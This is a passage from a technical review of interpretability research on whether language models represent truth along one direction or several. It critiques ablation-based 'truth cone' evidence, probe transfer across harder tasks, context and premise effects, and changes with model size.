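A vector can work when added even if the model never uses it, so ablation seems to be a stricter test. But, as in the earlier example with two vectors, a single readout direction can produce most of the ablation results too. Suppose that w is the only direction in the cone's span along which the activation has a component, and call that component c. Ablating a direction u at an angle θ from w then leaves

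c(1 − cos²θ)

along w. The table shows what this does to an average true statement, with c = 8 and the boundary at 5.

| Ablated direction | Angle from w | Component left along w | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| w, the middle of the cone | 0° | 0 | No |
| a typical random sample | 27° | 1.6 | No |
| halfway between two basis vectors | 51° | 4.8 | No |
| a basis vector | 63° | 6.4 | Yes |

None of the five basis vectors switches the answer by itself, but nearly every random sample does. If we draw the coefficients uniformly between zero and one, as Yu and colleagues did, fewer than one sample in a hundred is so close to a basis vector that it fails to switch the answer. An experimenter who measured only the average over 64 samples would report a switching rate near 100 per cent and conclude that the model had a five-dimensional cone.

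Yu and colleagues' table gives averages of this kind, without separate rates for the basis vectors. Wollschläger and colleagues observed in their work on refusal that the basis vectors tend to fail before the rest of the cone, and they added a separate training loss to strengthen them. A single readout direction would also make the basis vectors fail first.

High rates for all five basis vectors would be harder, but not impossible, to explain. Ablating one of them removes a fifth of the component along w, so the answer switches only if the boundary is above four fifths of c, as when true statements average +8, false ones +6, and the boundary is at +7. Ablation to zero is most misleading when both groups are far from zero, as they are here.

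### Where the linear model fails

Real models aren't linear, so w can differ between statements. At each activation, w is the gradient of the score, the direction in which a small change raises the score fastest. A score has only one gradient at each activation, so for any given statement, a small addition affects the score only through its component along w, however many dimensions truth has. Evidence for several readout directions can therefore come only from differences in w between statements or from interventions too large for the linear approximation.

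A large intervention can change the answer even if the added vector has no component along w. Transformers rescale activations to a standard length, so adding a perpendicular vector as long as the activation itself shrinks all the existing components by 29 per cent, which matters if the boundary isn't at zero. Yu and colleagues also ablate at every layer, so each layer computes its additions from activations that the ablation has already changed.

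In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) measured how well a linear description works for factual judgements. They asked four instruction-tuned models whether statements were true or false. The four included Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-7B, the models with the clearest five-dimensional cones. They studied single neurons, which are units within an MLP step that each add a multiple of a fixed vector to the residual stream. In each model, replacing the values of one or two neurons with those from a matching statement of the opposite truth value removed 53 to 57 per cent of the gap between the scores for the right and wrong answers.

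They then moved these neurons gradually from their normal values to their values for the opposite statement and measured how later parts of the model responded. In 68 of 81 cases, a later component's contribution changed roughly linearly. Lines fitted to the responses at three settings predicted the responses at intermediate settings fairly well, with R² between 0.65 and 0.91. The response levelled off when the neurons were moved past their values for the opposite statement.

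This suggests that a linear approximation is reasonable as long as an intervention stays within naturally occurring values. Ablation to zero doesn't guarantee this. Ahmad and colleagues calculate that the size of this intervention differs for every pair of statements, because the distance from zero depends on the data, and is sometimes well outside the natural range.

Of the 68 components, 52 opposed the neurons that the researchers changed. Weakening the original signal also weakened this opposition, so part of the preference for the answer remained. An ablation can therefore underestimate how much a direction contributes. It can also overshoot the boundary.

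### Perpendicular directions can still interact

People often take perpendicular directions to be independent, and within a single layer there is some justification for this. If r and v are perpendicular, removing the component along v leaves the component along r unchanged:

r · (x − (v · x)v) = r · x.

But the two components may still be statistically related. *I Bet You Did Not Mean That* (2024) proves that we can't infer from the angle between two directions whether their scores are independent. For example, the three coordinates of points spread evenly over a unit sphere are measured along perpendicular axes, but if the first is close to 1, the other two must be close to 0.

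Later layers can also make one direction depend on another. If a layer reads the component along v and writes part of its result along r, ablating v weakens the component along r from the next layer onwards. Wollschläger and colleagues made two refusal directions exactly perpendicular, but ablating either one still reduced how strongly the other appeared in later layers.

They therefore proposed a stricter criterion, representational independence. Two directions r and v meet it over a set of layers if, at each of those layers,

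- ablating v doesn't change the cosine between the activation and r, and
- ablating r doesn't change the cosine between the activation and v.

Their training method can enforce this approximately by adding the squared changes in these cosines to the loss. Yu and colleagues didn't test whether their truth vectors are representationally independent.

Such a test would be straightforward to run. An experimenter would put a few hundred true and false statements through the model, once normally and once with each basis vector ablated, and record how strongly the other four are present at the final token in every layer. Ablating random vectors would show how much change to expect by chance. Removing any component shortens the activation, which raises its cosine with the remaining components. If the removed component made up a tenth of the squared length, the other cosines would rise by about 5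 per cent. Comparing projections instead of cosines would avoid this effect.

Even passing the test wouldn't show that truth has several dimensions, because the test detects whether one direction affects another but not whether both feed into the same readout. In the counterexample, if the model reads its score along w and produces the answer immediately, no later layer can carry an effect from v₁ to v₂, so the two would count as representationally independent although both affect the answer through w.

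Changing two components together can reveal that they carry the same signal. In the models with two important neurons, Ahmad and colleagues found that small changes to both at once affected later components more than the sum of the effects of changing each alone. They suggest that when only one neuron changes, the other still carries part of the signal. An experimenter who tested the neurons one at a time could mistake one shared signal for two separate representations.

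### The overlaps with the difference in means

Yu and colleagues' other argument for several dimensions is that most of their basis vectors don't overlap with the difference-in-means direction. They give these cosines for cones with two to five dimensions:

| Basis vector and model | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| first, Gemma-2-9B | 0.123 | 0.145 | 0.200 | 0.226 |
| first, "Qwen-2.5-9B" | −0.157 | 0.182 | 0.134 | 0.167 |
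| all others, both models | about 10⁻⁹ | about 10⁻⁹ | about 10⁻⁹ | about 10⁻⁹ |

The cosines near 10⁻⁹ are much too small to be a finding about the model. In Gemma-2-9B's 3,584 dimensions, two random vectors typically have a cosine of about 0.017 in magnitude. They have roughly a one in two million chance of a cosine smaller than 10⁻⁸ in magnitude, yet all twenty of these cosines are that small. They are about the size of the rounding error that ordinary 32-bit arithmetic leaves after a program makes two vectors perpendicular.

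So some step in the procedure probably forced these vectors to be perpendicular to the difference in means. The published cone algorithm makes the basis vectors perpendicular only to one another. Yu and colleagues may have added a constraint, or they may have rotated each basis after training, since any space spanned by several vectors has a basis in which only one vector overlaps with a given direction. Either way, the zeros don't show that the model keeps the difference in means separate from other truth directions.

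In Gemma-2-9B, the first vector's overlaps with the difference in means are 7 to 14 times the typical random value, so the search found something related to that difference. But a cosine of 0.226 is still an angle of 77 degrees. If the other vectors are exactly perpendicular to the difference in means, the five-dimensional span contains only about 5 per cent of the difference's squared length.

The forced zeros could be useful for testing uniqueness. If ablating only a vector with no component along the difference in means reliably switches answers, then the difference in means isn't the only direction that can switch them. The model could still have a single readout direction that overlaps with both vectors.

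Some inconsistencies in the paper make the comparison harder to interpret. Its list of models doesn't include a "Qwen-2.5-9B", so it is unclear which model the second set of cosines describes. The limitations section gives the range of model sizes as 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, but the experiments include models with 9 and 14 billion and none with 1.5 billion. It is also unclear whether the one-dimensional switching rates come from the difference in means or from a trained vector. These problems don't invalidate the switching rates for larger cones, but they limit what we can conclude from comparing the two methods.

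### Truth or the word "Yes"?

Even a cone with several readout directions might not represent truth, because a vector for the answer the model is about to give would satisfy the training losses just as well.

A third kind of vector could represent whether the city and the country belong together, and t_P may be one. The table shows what adding each kind should do if it has only its intended effect.

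| Statement | "Yes" means | Normal answer | Add truth | Add "Yes" | Add city–country match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in Australia. | true | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Paris is in Australia. | false | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Paris is not in France. | true | No | Yes | Yes | No |

Yu and colleagues tested only prompts like the one in the first row, where all three vectors have the same effect. The second row uses a reversed answer format, and the third uses a negated statement. Testing both of these kinds of prompts would distinguish the three possibilities.

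The controls that Yu and colleagues do report can't replace these tests. We learn little from changing the answer words to "true" and "false", because one vector can promote several words for agreement at once. The most important neuron that Ahmad and colleagues found in Llama-3-8B promotes both "true" and "yes", and suppresses "false". Another component in that model suppresses both "correct" and its Chinese equivalent, so a vector can affect words for the same idea in several languages without changing how the model judges a statement. This may explain why steered models sometimes answered in other languages.

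Some evidence suggests that asking for an answer affects the truth directions researchers find. Poulis and colleagues found that directions from bare statements differed from those from prompts that asked whether the statement was correct and ended in "Answer:". Changing the final colon to a full stop had little effect, but leaving out "Answer" made the directions very similar to those from bare statements. The cones come from the end of a prompt that asks for an answer, where it is especially hard to separate truth from the answer the model is about to give.

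The choice of token can also affect how many dimensions truth seems to have. Vicidomini normally measured activations at the full stop after a statement. When he left out the full stop, the last token was the word that made the statement true or false. The average gap in AUROC between a full linear probe and his single direction then shrank from 0.094 to 0.016, so truth looked almost one-dimensional. He attributes this to the final word's identity, which a single direction can capture. He was reading activations rather than steering them, but his result shows how researchers can mistake the word at the measured position for the model's judgement.

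Yu and colleagues also give no switching rates for random directions. Vicidomini did include a random-direction control. When he removed the component along his truth direction from the MLP's output, truth became easier to read in 17 of 18 cases, while removing a random direction changed nothing. The cones need the same comparison with random vectors, as well as the control with randomly divided statements.

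### The best defence of the cone

The strongest evidence for the cone comes from combining ablation with the tests on unrelated text. To pass both, a vector must normally be present in the activations, affect answers to factual questions, and have little effect elsewhere. Few random vectors would meet all these conditions. The failed search for a sentiment cone is further evidence for the cone found for truth.

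This is a good reply to the objection that the vectors are arbitrary, but it doesn't answer the other two. Five vectors that share one readout direction can all be normally present and all matter for factual questions. A vector for the answer "Yes" would also meet the conditions, because it would be present whenever the model was about to say "Yes", and removing it would hardly affect how the model summarizes a text.

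### An experiment that would decide

The decisive experiment would count the readout directions instead of the vectors that can change an answer. It could go as follows:

1. For many statements, compute the gradient of the "Yes"-minus-"No" score at the layer and token where the cone works. Include several topics, negated statements and prompts with the reversed answer format.
2. Find how many perpendicular directions are needed to account for nearly all of these gradients.
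3. Remove those directions from each basis vector of the cone, restore the vector to its original length, and use it for addition and ablation again. Compare its effect with that of random vectors of the same length.

If the gradients for ordinary prompts nearly all lie along one direction, and the trimmed basis vectors no longer change answers, a single readout explains the cone. That readout is for truth if the gradients reverse when "Yes" means "false", and for the word "Yes" if they stay the same. If the trimmed vectors still work much better than random ones, the model has another route from these vectors to the answer, which would be evidence for more than one dimension.

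*Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) applies a similar approach to 50 other concepts. The method finds the directions that most affect later processing and restricts linear probes to the strongest 8 to 128. The restricted probes steer much better than ordinary ones and detect the concepts nearly as well. Much of an ordinary probe's vector therefore seems to have little effect on the output, like the remainders in the counterexample.

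Finding a single readout late in the model wouldn't prove that truth has only one dimension earlier on. A model could represent truth in several ways and combine them just before it answers, since a yes-or-no question requires only one decision. An experimenter would therefore have to count the directions again in earlier layers, at the full stop that ends the statement.

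## Where a direction found on simple statements stops working

A single direction has worked best at reading truth, but mostly on sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France", which a model can judge by recalling one fact. Directions often fail on lies and on other kinds of truth, where the subject matter or purpose of the sentence changes. Several groups have instead kept the facts familiar but made the statement harder to judge, put other text around it, or changed its spelling.

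### From recalling to counting

Poulis and colleagues tested four instruction-tuned models: Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters, and Gemma models with 2 and 9 billion. They built six factual tasks from the same facts about cities, so the harder tasks require no new knowledge, and added three arithmetic tasks. The last column of the table gives the percentage of variance in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's layer 25 activations that lies along each task's own truth direction.

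| Task | Example of the form | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| F0, one fact | The city of Paris is in France. | 17.0 |
| F1, negation | The city of Paris is not in Australia. | 13.6 |
| F2, two facts | It is the case both that the city of Lyon is in France and the city of Bonn is in Germany. | 29.3 |
| F3, counting over two cities | Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Lyon. | 3.3 |
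| F4, counting over five | Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Munich, Paris, Beijing, Dortmund. | 1.1 |
| F5, two counts over six | Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany and 1 in Spain: Athens, Paris, Munich, Madrid, Berlin, Boston. | 1.1 |
| A1, one operation | 37 + 15 = 52 | 1.0 |
| A2, two operations | (37 + 15) − 4 = 48 | 0.7 |
| A3, three operations | (37 + 15)/(12 − 8) = 13 | 0.5 |

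False equations are off by 1 to 10, so a rough estimate is often not enough to reject them.

When Poulis and colleagues trained and tested a probe on the same task, it was almost perfect on F0 to F3 from the early or middle layers onwards. Truth became readable only in much later layers for arithmetic and for counting over five or six cities. This makes sense if the model can look up a city's country early on but has to compute a sum or a count before it can check the statement.

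Directions from easy tasks did not carry over to hard ones. At layer 25, a probe trained on F0 did well on F1 and F2 but much worse on F4 and F5. Training on F3, a somewhat harder task, didn't help either. That probe had an AUROC of only 0.57 on F4, compared with 0.82 for a probe trained on F4 itself. In arithmetic, the A1 probe did worse on A2 and worse still on A3, and the A2 probe stayed below 0.65 on A3.

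F3 hardly requires counting, so its result is less surprising than it looks. To judge the F3 example, a model only has to check that both cities are in France, which is the same work F2 requires. Poulis and colleagues suspect that the models take this shortcut, since truth becomes readable at about the same depth for F3 as for F2. The 0.57 therefore probably measures transfer from a two-fact task to a counting task, rather than from a short count to a longer one.

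### Length, wording or a missing answer

These failures have at least three possible explanations. The direction may represent some other property that correlates with truth in simple statements. The model may not have computed whether the harder statements are true. Or the length or wording of the harder statements may interfere with the probe.

Length probably doesn't explain why probes do worse on the harder factual tasks, although Poulis and colleagues acknowledge that their statements get longer as they get harder. The F2 example above has 21 words and the F4 example has 14, yet probes do much better on F2. When the researchers also tried lists of three and four cities, the AUROC of a probe trained on the task itself dropped from about 1 to about 0.8 with three cities, and further cities made little difference. If length were the cause, we would expect each extra city to lower the AUROC.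 Wording doesn't explain the drop either, because F3 and F4 use the same sentence with different lists.

Probes trained on other tasks fail on A3 partly because there is almost no linear signal about the answer at the token they read. Even a probe trained on A3 itself had an AUROC of only 0.59 under one of the prompts. The other probes' failure on A3 is therefore weak evidence about what their directions represent.

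F4 is different, because its own probe reached 0.82 on activations where the F3 probe reached only 0.57. Those activations contain information about whether the statement is true, and the F3 direction misses most of it. But 0.82 is too far from perfect to rule out, as Poulis and colleagues do, that the direction fails to transfer because the model can't do the task. The model may represent only roughly how many cities match, which would be enough to reject "exactly 5" when the answer is 1 but not "exactly 3" when the answer is 2. Checking whether the F4 probe's errors are concentrated on near misses would test this.

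A direction that measured whether each city matches the country would also fail on F4, because the number of matches alone doesn't determine whether the stated number is right. But this can't fully explain the failure, because in later layers the F0 probe still fails on F4 even though it works on negated statements, which a pure match direction would get backwards.

Poulis and colleagues did not examine the models' own answers, which would be the most useful missing evidence. If a model answers F4 questions at close to chance, we should expect a poor probe score. If it answers them well, the final token's activation must contain the answer in some form that the F0 direction doesn't capture. Scoring the same probe separately on statements the model judges correctly and statements it gets wrong would show how much of the failure is due to the direction.

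Training one probe on all nine tasks would also help. Poulis and colleagues trained each probe on a single task, and Liu and colleagues showed that such probes can fail even when a more general direction exists. The A1 direction accounts for about as little of the variance as the F4 direction and still separates correct equations from incorrect ones at layer 25, so F4's low variance isn't an obstacle in itself.

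### Asking for a judgement

In the experiments so far, the model only read the statement. Poulis and colleagues also tried putting the question "Is the following correct?" before the statement and "Answer:" after it. For the recall tasks F0 to F2, the truth directions found with this prompt were almost perpendicular to those found without it. When they worded the request for a judgement differently, such as by asking whether the statement is true or false, the directions were very similar to one another.

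Ying and colleagues showed that a low cosine doesn't prove that a probe will fail, but Poulis and colleagues also tested the old probes on the new activations. The arithmetic probes lost some accuracy but still worked. The F0 and F1 probes failed sharply at particular layers, and the F3 to F5 probes did much worse throughout.

Yet asking the model for a judgement made some directions more general. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the A1 probe's average AUROC on the three recall tasks rose from 0.96 to 1.00. The A2 probe transferred poorly without a question but reached 0.96 with one. So a direction computed from sums with two operations can classify statements about cities almost perfectly if the model is asked to judge both the sums and the statements. In the Gemma models, mainly transfer from the counting tasks to the recall tasks improved. No prompt made the recall directions work on the harder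 counting tasks.

Two controls help explain the improvement. One replaced the question with the nonsense sentence "Green table running bright." and the other with "Read the following sentence." Both kept "Answer:" at the end. The directions again differed from the originals, though less than with a real question, but they transferred between tasks about as well as with no added text. The word "Answer" changes the direction, as the comparison in the previous section suggested, but it doesn't improve transfer without a question about correctness.

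A model reading a sum may not compare its own result with the one on the page unless the question prompts it to. Alternatively, the question may make the model prepare an answer, and the probe may detect a coming "yes" or "correct" in both tasks. As with the cones, prompts in which "yes" means "false" could distinguish these interpretations, but Poulis and colleagues didn't include any.

### A premise before the statement

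Earlier text can also change what the right answer is. Suppose a prompt contains "December is not during the winter for New York" and then "In New York, days are shortest in December". A probe could reasonably score the second sentence by what the model learned in training or by what follows from the first sentence. In *Truth-value judgment in language models*, Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) studied which of these happens in Llama-2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters and in two versions of the 7-billion-parameter model OLMo.

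Each input contained a premise, which the text called correct or incorrect, followed by a hypothesis. Some inputs came from school science questions and others from descriptions of pictures that the model couldn't see. In Llama-2-7B, a logistic regression probe trained on science hypotheses without premises still gave outputs that depended on the premise. At layer 16, when the text called the premise correct, the probe gave an average probability of 0.78 to hypotheses that the premise supported and 0.24 to those it contradicted, a gap of 0.54. When the text called the same premises incorrect, the averages were 0.59 and 0.41, a gap of 0.18.

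The probe's scores fell between what two simple accounts would predict. If the labels had no effect and only the content of each premise mattered, the gap would stay the same. If the model treated the labels as accurate, a supporting premise that the text called incorrect should not raise the hypothesis's score above what it was without the premise.

Irrelevant text was a bigger problem. Schouten and colleagues replaced the premise with an unrelated sentence or random characters, then divided the resulting change in the probe's output by the change the real premise caused. For the same probe, the average ratio was 0.90 for unrelated sentences and 1.04 for random characters, so irrelevant text moved the score about as much as a relevant premise did. Training on hypotheses with premises reduced both ratios to between 0.5 and 0.6 for the most accurate logistic regression probe. These averages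 may exaggerate the problem because the ratio can be very large when the real premise hardly changes the probe's output, although Schouten and colleagues left out the most extreme values.

The picture descriptions show that a direction can respond to a premise's content without responding properly to whether the premise is asserted. Calling the premises incorrect increased the gap between supported and contradicted descriptions from 0.35 to 0.51 at layer 13, but halved the gap at layer 20. Two experimenters who each looked at only one of these layers could therefore draw opposite conclusions about the same model.

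Schouten and colleagues also shifted the representation of the premise along the truth direction in Llama-2-13B, then measured the hypothesis along the same direction. Shifting an affirmed premise towards "false" lowered the probability of hypotheses it supported, by up to about ten percentage points, and raised the probability of those it contradicted. Because the two groups moved in opposite ways, the direction does not merely make all later sentences look more or less plausible. But the shifted tokens included the word "correct", so the intervention might have produced the same results by making "correct" look like "incorrect".

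In the later layers of the OLMo model, instruction tuning also made the probe's scores depend much more on whether the text affirmed or denied the premise. Schouten and colleagues suggest that this training makes a model more likely to treat earlier assertions as true.

### The angle between two truth vectors

Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026), in *How Context Shapes Truth*, studied how context changes activations in four instruction-tuned models with 3 to 12 billion parameters. They told each model either to support a claim or to refute it, with and without a relevant passage, and recorded the activation just before the reply. For each claim, they subtracted the activation for the false reply from the activation for the true one. They measured the angle between the resulting vectors with and without the passage, and compared their lengths.

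The two vectors were nearly perpendicular in the early layers and became much more similar in the middle ones. In the Llama model, the angle between them started to fall around layer 9 and reached its minimum, still above zero, near layer 15. On some datasets it grew again in later layers. In Llama's final layer, passages that contradicted what the model had learned turned the vector 13 to 22 degrees further than irrelevant text did.

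Context usually made the vector longer. In the Llama model's final layer, the ratio of the vector's squared length with context to its squared length without context ranged from 1.01 to 1.34 across eight datasets. A ratio of 1.34 means the vector was about 16 per cent longer. In the Mistral model, some passages shortened the vector, with ratios as low as 0.85.

However, these measurements don't depend on which claims are true, so shuffling all the labels would leave every result the same. For each claim, let d be the activation for supporting it minus the activation for refuting it. The truth vector is d if the claim is true and −d if it is false. The claim has the same label with and without the passage, so a false label reverses both vectors, which changes neither their lengths nor the angle between them.

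The angles that Adarsh and colleagues measured therefore show how context changes the difference between supporting a claim and refuting it. This change may be related to truth, especially when the passage contradicts what the model has learned, but the angles can't show that a truth direction rotates. To show that, the researchers could compare the differences in means with and without context, using shuffled labels as a baseline.

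### Typos, odd word order and translation

A direction that represents truth should also work when the spelling of a statement changes. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) added typos and stray punctuation to statements, reordered their words in the style of the *Star Wars* character Yoda, and translated them into French and Spanish. They tested ten models from four families.

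They trained a new probe on each altered version, whereas most transfer experiments reuse the old one. An old probe can fail on misspelled sentences even if truth is still readable along another direction. If a new probe fails too, true and false statements have become less separated, at least as far as that kind of probe can detect.

On simple statements in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the probes had AUROCs of at least 0.96 before the text was altered. The scores fell as the altered text became less probable to the model. Translation was an exception, since it lowered the scores considerably but hardly changed the text's probability. Errors by the translation program could account for some of that drop.

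Haller and colleagues found no such loss from negation when they trained the non-linear probe on negated statements. They conclude that the trained probes, not the models' representations, caused the earlier failures on negated statements, which agrees with Bürger and colleagues' explanation.

The main question about the altered sentences is whether the model still understood them. Haller and colleagues tried to answer it by selecting exam questions that the model had answered correctly, and found that the separation between true and false statements declined about as fast as it did for the full set. But the model had answered the original versions, so this doesn't show that it could still answer the altered ones. The model's own true-or-false judgements also deteriorated as the text became less probable, even faster than the probes did. This suggests that the alterations damaged the model's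 ability to judge the statements, and not just how well a particular direction reads the result.

Haller and colleagues didn't test whether directions still work on natural paraphrases, because paraphrases are hard to generate automatically without changing the meaning. A paraphrase like "Paris is a French city" would be a fairer test of whether a direction depends on wording than a sentence full of typos.

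### From statements to questions and answers

Some large changes in format hurt probes surprisingly little. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained probes on simple affirmative and negated statements in Llama-3.1-8B. The probes also did better than chance on statements joined by "and" or "or", exam questions with correct and incorrect answers, trivia, and questions about a passage in the prompt. For three of the topics, they did notably better on statements joined by "and" than on those joined by "or".

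On the exam questions, probes trained on simple statements generally had higher AUROCs than probes trained on other exam questions. This suggests that directions found on simple statements capture more than the peculiarities of short sentences. Simple statements may be better training data because they contain fewer irrelevant differences for a probe to pick up.

Bao and colleagues also tested whether the probes themselves were creating the separation. They replaced the model's weights with random numbers and trained probes on statements about animals. The AUROCs fell from 1.0 to between 0.50 and 0.58, so the separation depends on what the model has learned.

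Their definition of success was lenient, since any AUROC above 0.5 counted. A practical test gives a better idea of the size of the effect. The model answered trivia questions 20 times each, and 55.3 per cent of its answers were right. The probe accepted 80.3 per cent of the answers, and 64.1 per cent of those were right. It follows that only about a fifth of the rejected answers were right, so a rejection was informative, but the probe rejected only about 35 per cent of the wrong answers.

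Bao and colleagues also put worked examples before each exam question. Examples with wrong answers affected the AUROC almost exactly as correct ones did. This result and the finding that even random characters move a probe's score can both hold, because the two studies measured different things. If extra text raises every score by the same amount, the AUROC stays the same, even though the old cut-off between true and false may no longer work.

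### Statements that are neither true nor false

Some statements don't belong on either side of a cut-off between true and false. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* classes a statement as neither true nor false for a model if what the model has learned doesn't sufficiently support either the statement or its negation. For example, both names in "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates" are invented. A single direction still gives this statement a score, and a score near the middle could also come from a statement about a real city that the model is unsure about.

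In *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) used such sentences to test how stable truth judgements are in 21 models. They compared invented names with famous fictional ones, such as Bikini Bottom, SpongeBob's home. Their probe had separate directions for true, false and neither. They retrained it with some of the "neither" sentences labelled as true, then counted how many ordinary true statements it no longer classified as true. The median share was below 2 per cent for cities, 4 per cent for medical treatments and 8 per cent for word definitions.

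The models' answers were much less stable. Dies and colleagues asked models whether a real statement was true, false or neither, and put 100 invented or fictional statements before each question. After invented statements about cities, the median model stopped accepting a little over half of the true statements it had accepted before. After statements about famous fictional cities, the median was 27 per cent.

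The experiments don't show that the internal representation of truth stays stable while the answers change, because they altered different things. Retraining the probe changed only the labels and left the model's activations the same, whereas adding 100 sentences to the prompt changed the activations. The retraining also enlarged the set of sentences that the probe should accept, while the real true statements kept their labels, so there was little reason to expect the probe to start rejecting them. Testing whether the representation stays stable would require applying the original probe to real statements that follow the invented ones.

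### Truth or recall?

A direction could separate true from false on all the simple statements and still represent how strongly the model associates two names. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) make a similar argument in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*. They argue that a model's hidden states mainly reflect whether it is recalling something it has learned, regardless of whether the result is true.

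Cheang and colleagues had Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B complete 12,293 factual prompts, then divided the wrong answers into two kinds. If a model completes "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago", it may be relying on a strong association between the two names. If it names a birthplace for someone it has learned nothing about, its answer is closer to a guess. To tell these apart, they blocked the model's attention to the person's name. They classed an error as associated if blocking it changed the model's predictions more than it did for the average correct answer.

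Probes at the last token of the prompt distinguished correct answers from guesses well, with an AUROC of 0.93 in Llama and 0.92 in Mistral. They were much worse at distinguishing correct answers from associated errors, with AUROCs of 0.69 and 0.63. The probability the model gave to its answer was less useful still, with an AUROC of about 0.5 for associated errors in both models. When Llama was trained to refuse, it learned to refuse 82 per cent of the prompts on which it would have guessed, but only 33 per cent of those that led to associated errors.

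These results show that a probe can look like a good error detector because most errors in its test are guesses. They are weaker evidence about truth directions, because Cheang and colleagues studied the model's activations before it answered, not its activations on a finished statement. As in other studies of a model's own errors, the model may also represent some of its wrong answers as true.

To test whether a direction measures truth or association, an experimenter could collect false associations that the model produces, turn them into statements, and keep those that the model classifies as false. The experimenter could then score these statements with a direction computed from statements about cities. High scores would suggest that the direction measures association, and low scores that it measures something closer to truth. The standard datasets can't provide this test, because their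 false statements pair each city with a wrong country that usually has no special connection to it, such as Denver with Vietnam.

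## What changes with model size

In larger models, true and false statements of different kinds separate along more similar directions, which supports the idea of a single truth direction. But larger models also seem to have a greater number of perpendicular directions that can switch their answers, which counts against the idea that only one direction matters.

### Number comparisons in three sizes of LLaMA-2

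Marks and Tegmark put "larger than" and "smaller than" statements about numbers together and looked for the two directions along which the activations varied most. The result depended on the size of the model:

- At 7 billion parameters, statements grouped by surface features, such as whether they contained the word "eighty".
- At 13 billion, true statements separated from false ones, but in opposite directions for the two kinds of comparison.
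- At 70 billion, both kinds separated along the same direction.

The direction in the 13-billion-parameter model might track whether the first number is larger, rather than whether the statement is true. That would produce the same reversal, because when the first number is larger, "larger than" statements are true and "smaller than" statements are false. This explanation fails for the largest model, where the shared direction classifies both kinds of statement correctly.

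Plots like these show only the most prominent features, so the smallest model could have a truth direction that accounts for too little of the variation to appear. Trained probes are a better test, and they also transferred between datasets less well in the smallest model than in the other two. Bao and colleagues found something similar when they measured the ratio of the distance between true and false statements to the spread within each group. In Llama-2-7B, this ratio had a clear peak only for Spanish translations, and the other five topics showed little separation at any layer.

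### Interventions at 13 and 70 billion parameters

Marks and Tegmark also repeated their interventions on Spanish translations in the largest model. The table gives the normalized indirect effects for both sizes.

| Training text | Method | False to true, 13B | False to true, 70B | True to false, 13B | True to false, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cities | logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.55 | 0.19 | 0.99 |
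| cities | difference in means | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| cities and negated cities | logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.61 | 0.52 | 1.00 |
| cities and negated cities | difference in means | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| cities and negated cities | contrast-consistent search | 0.31 | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.96 |
| larger than | logistic regression | 0.28 | 0.61 | 0.27 | 0.96 |
| larger than | difference in means | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.79 | 1.01 |
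| larger than and smaller than | logistic regression | 0.07 | 0.54 | 0.13 | 1.02 |
| larger than and smaller than | difference in means | 0.26 | 0.66 | 0.53 | 1.03 |
| larger than and smaller than | contrast-consistent search | 0.08 | 0.57 | 0.17 | 1.02 |
| likely and unlikely text | logistic regression | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.46 |
| likely and unlikely text | difference in means | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.27 |

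In the larger model, logistic regression nearly catches up with the difference in means. Averaged over the four sets of true and false statements, its effect rises from 0.20 to 0.58 on false statements and from 0.28 to 0.99 on true ones. The difference in means improves less, from 0.65 to 0.68 on false statements and from 0.80 to 0.97 on true ones. One possible reason is that the two methods find more similar directions in the larger model. In this experiment, the step along a logistic regression vector is shorter the further the vector points from the difference in means, so a smaller angle would also make the intervention stronger. Measuring the angle at both sizes would test this explanation.

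The results for number comparisons fit the idea of a shared direction. At 13 billion parameters, adding "smaller than" statements weakened the difference in means, perhaps because two opposite directions cancelled out. If so, the loss should disappear in a model where both kinds of statement separate in the same direction. This happens at 70 billion parameters, where the effect is 0.67 without the "smaller than" statements and 0.66 with them.

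In the larger model, making a true statement look false is also easier than the reverse. Every vector computed from true and false statements scores at least 0.89 from true to false, but only 0.54 to 0.81 from false to true. A general tendency to answer "FALSE" when activations are disturbed can't fully explain this, because the difference in means from likely and unlikely text scores higher from false to true (0.68) than from true to false (0.27).

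In this model, turning "FALSE" into "TRUE" doesn't distinguish truth from likelihood, because the likelihood vector's score of 0.68 equals the average for the four truth vectors. Turning "TRUE" into "FALSE" does distinguish them, since the truth vectors average 0.97 and the likelihood vector scores 0.27.

### Cones at five model sizes

Yu and colleagues searched for cones in three Qwen2.5 models and two Gemma-2 models. The table gives each model's average answer switching rates, in per cent, and its width, which is the number of dimensions in its residual stream.

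| Model | Width | 1 dimension | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 2,304 | 100 | 100 | 53.7 | 43.1 | 27.1 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 2,048 | 98.6 | 45.1 | 67.2 | 78.9 | 65.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3,584 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 3,584 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 98.6 | 97.3 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 5,120 | 100 | 100 | 98.6 | 91.2 | 100 |

The three larger models stay above 91 per cent throughout. Gemma-2-2B falls to 27.1 per cent at five dimensions, and Qwen2.5-3B moves up and down. Yu and colleagues suggest that beyond a certain number of dimensions, the extra vectors begin to capture unrelated features, and that this number is lower in small models.

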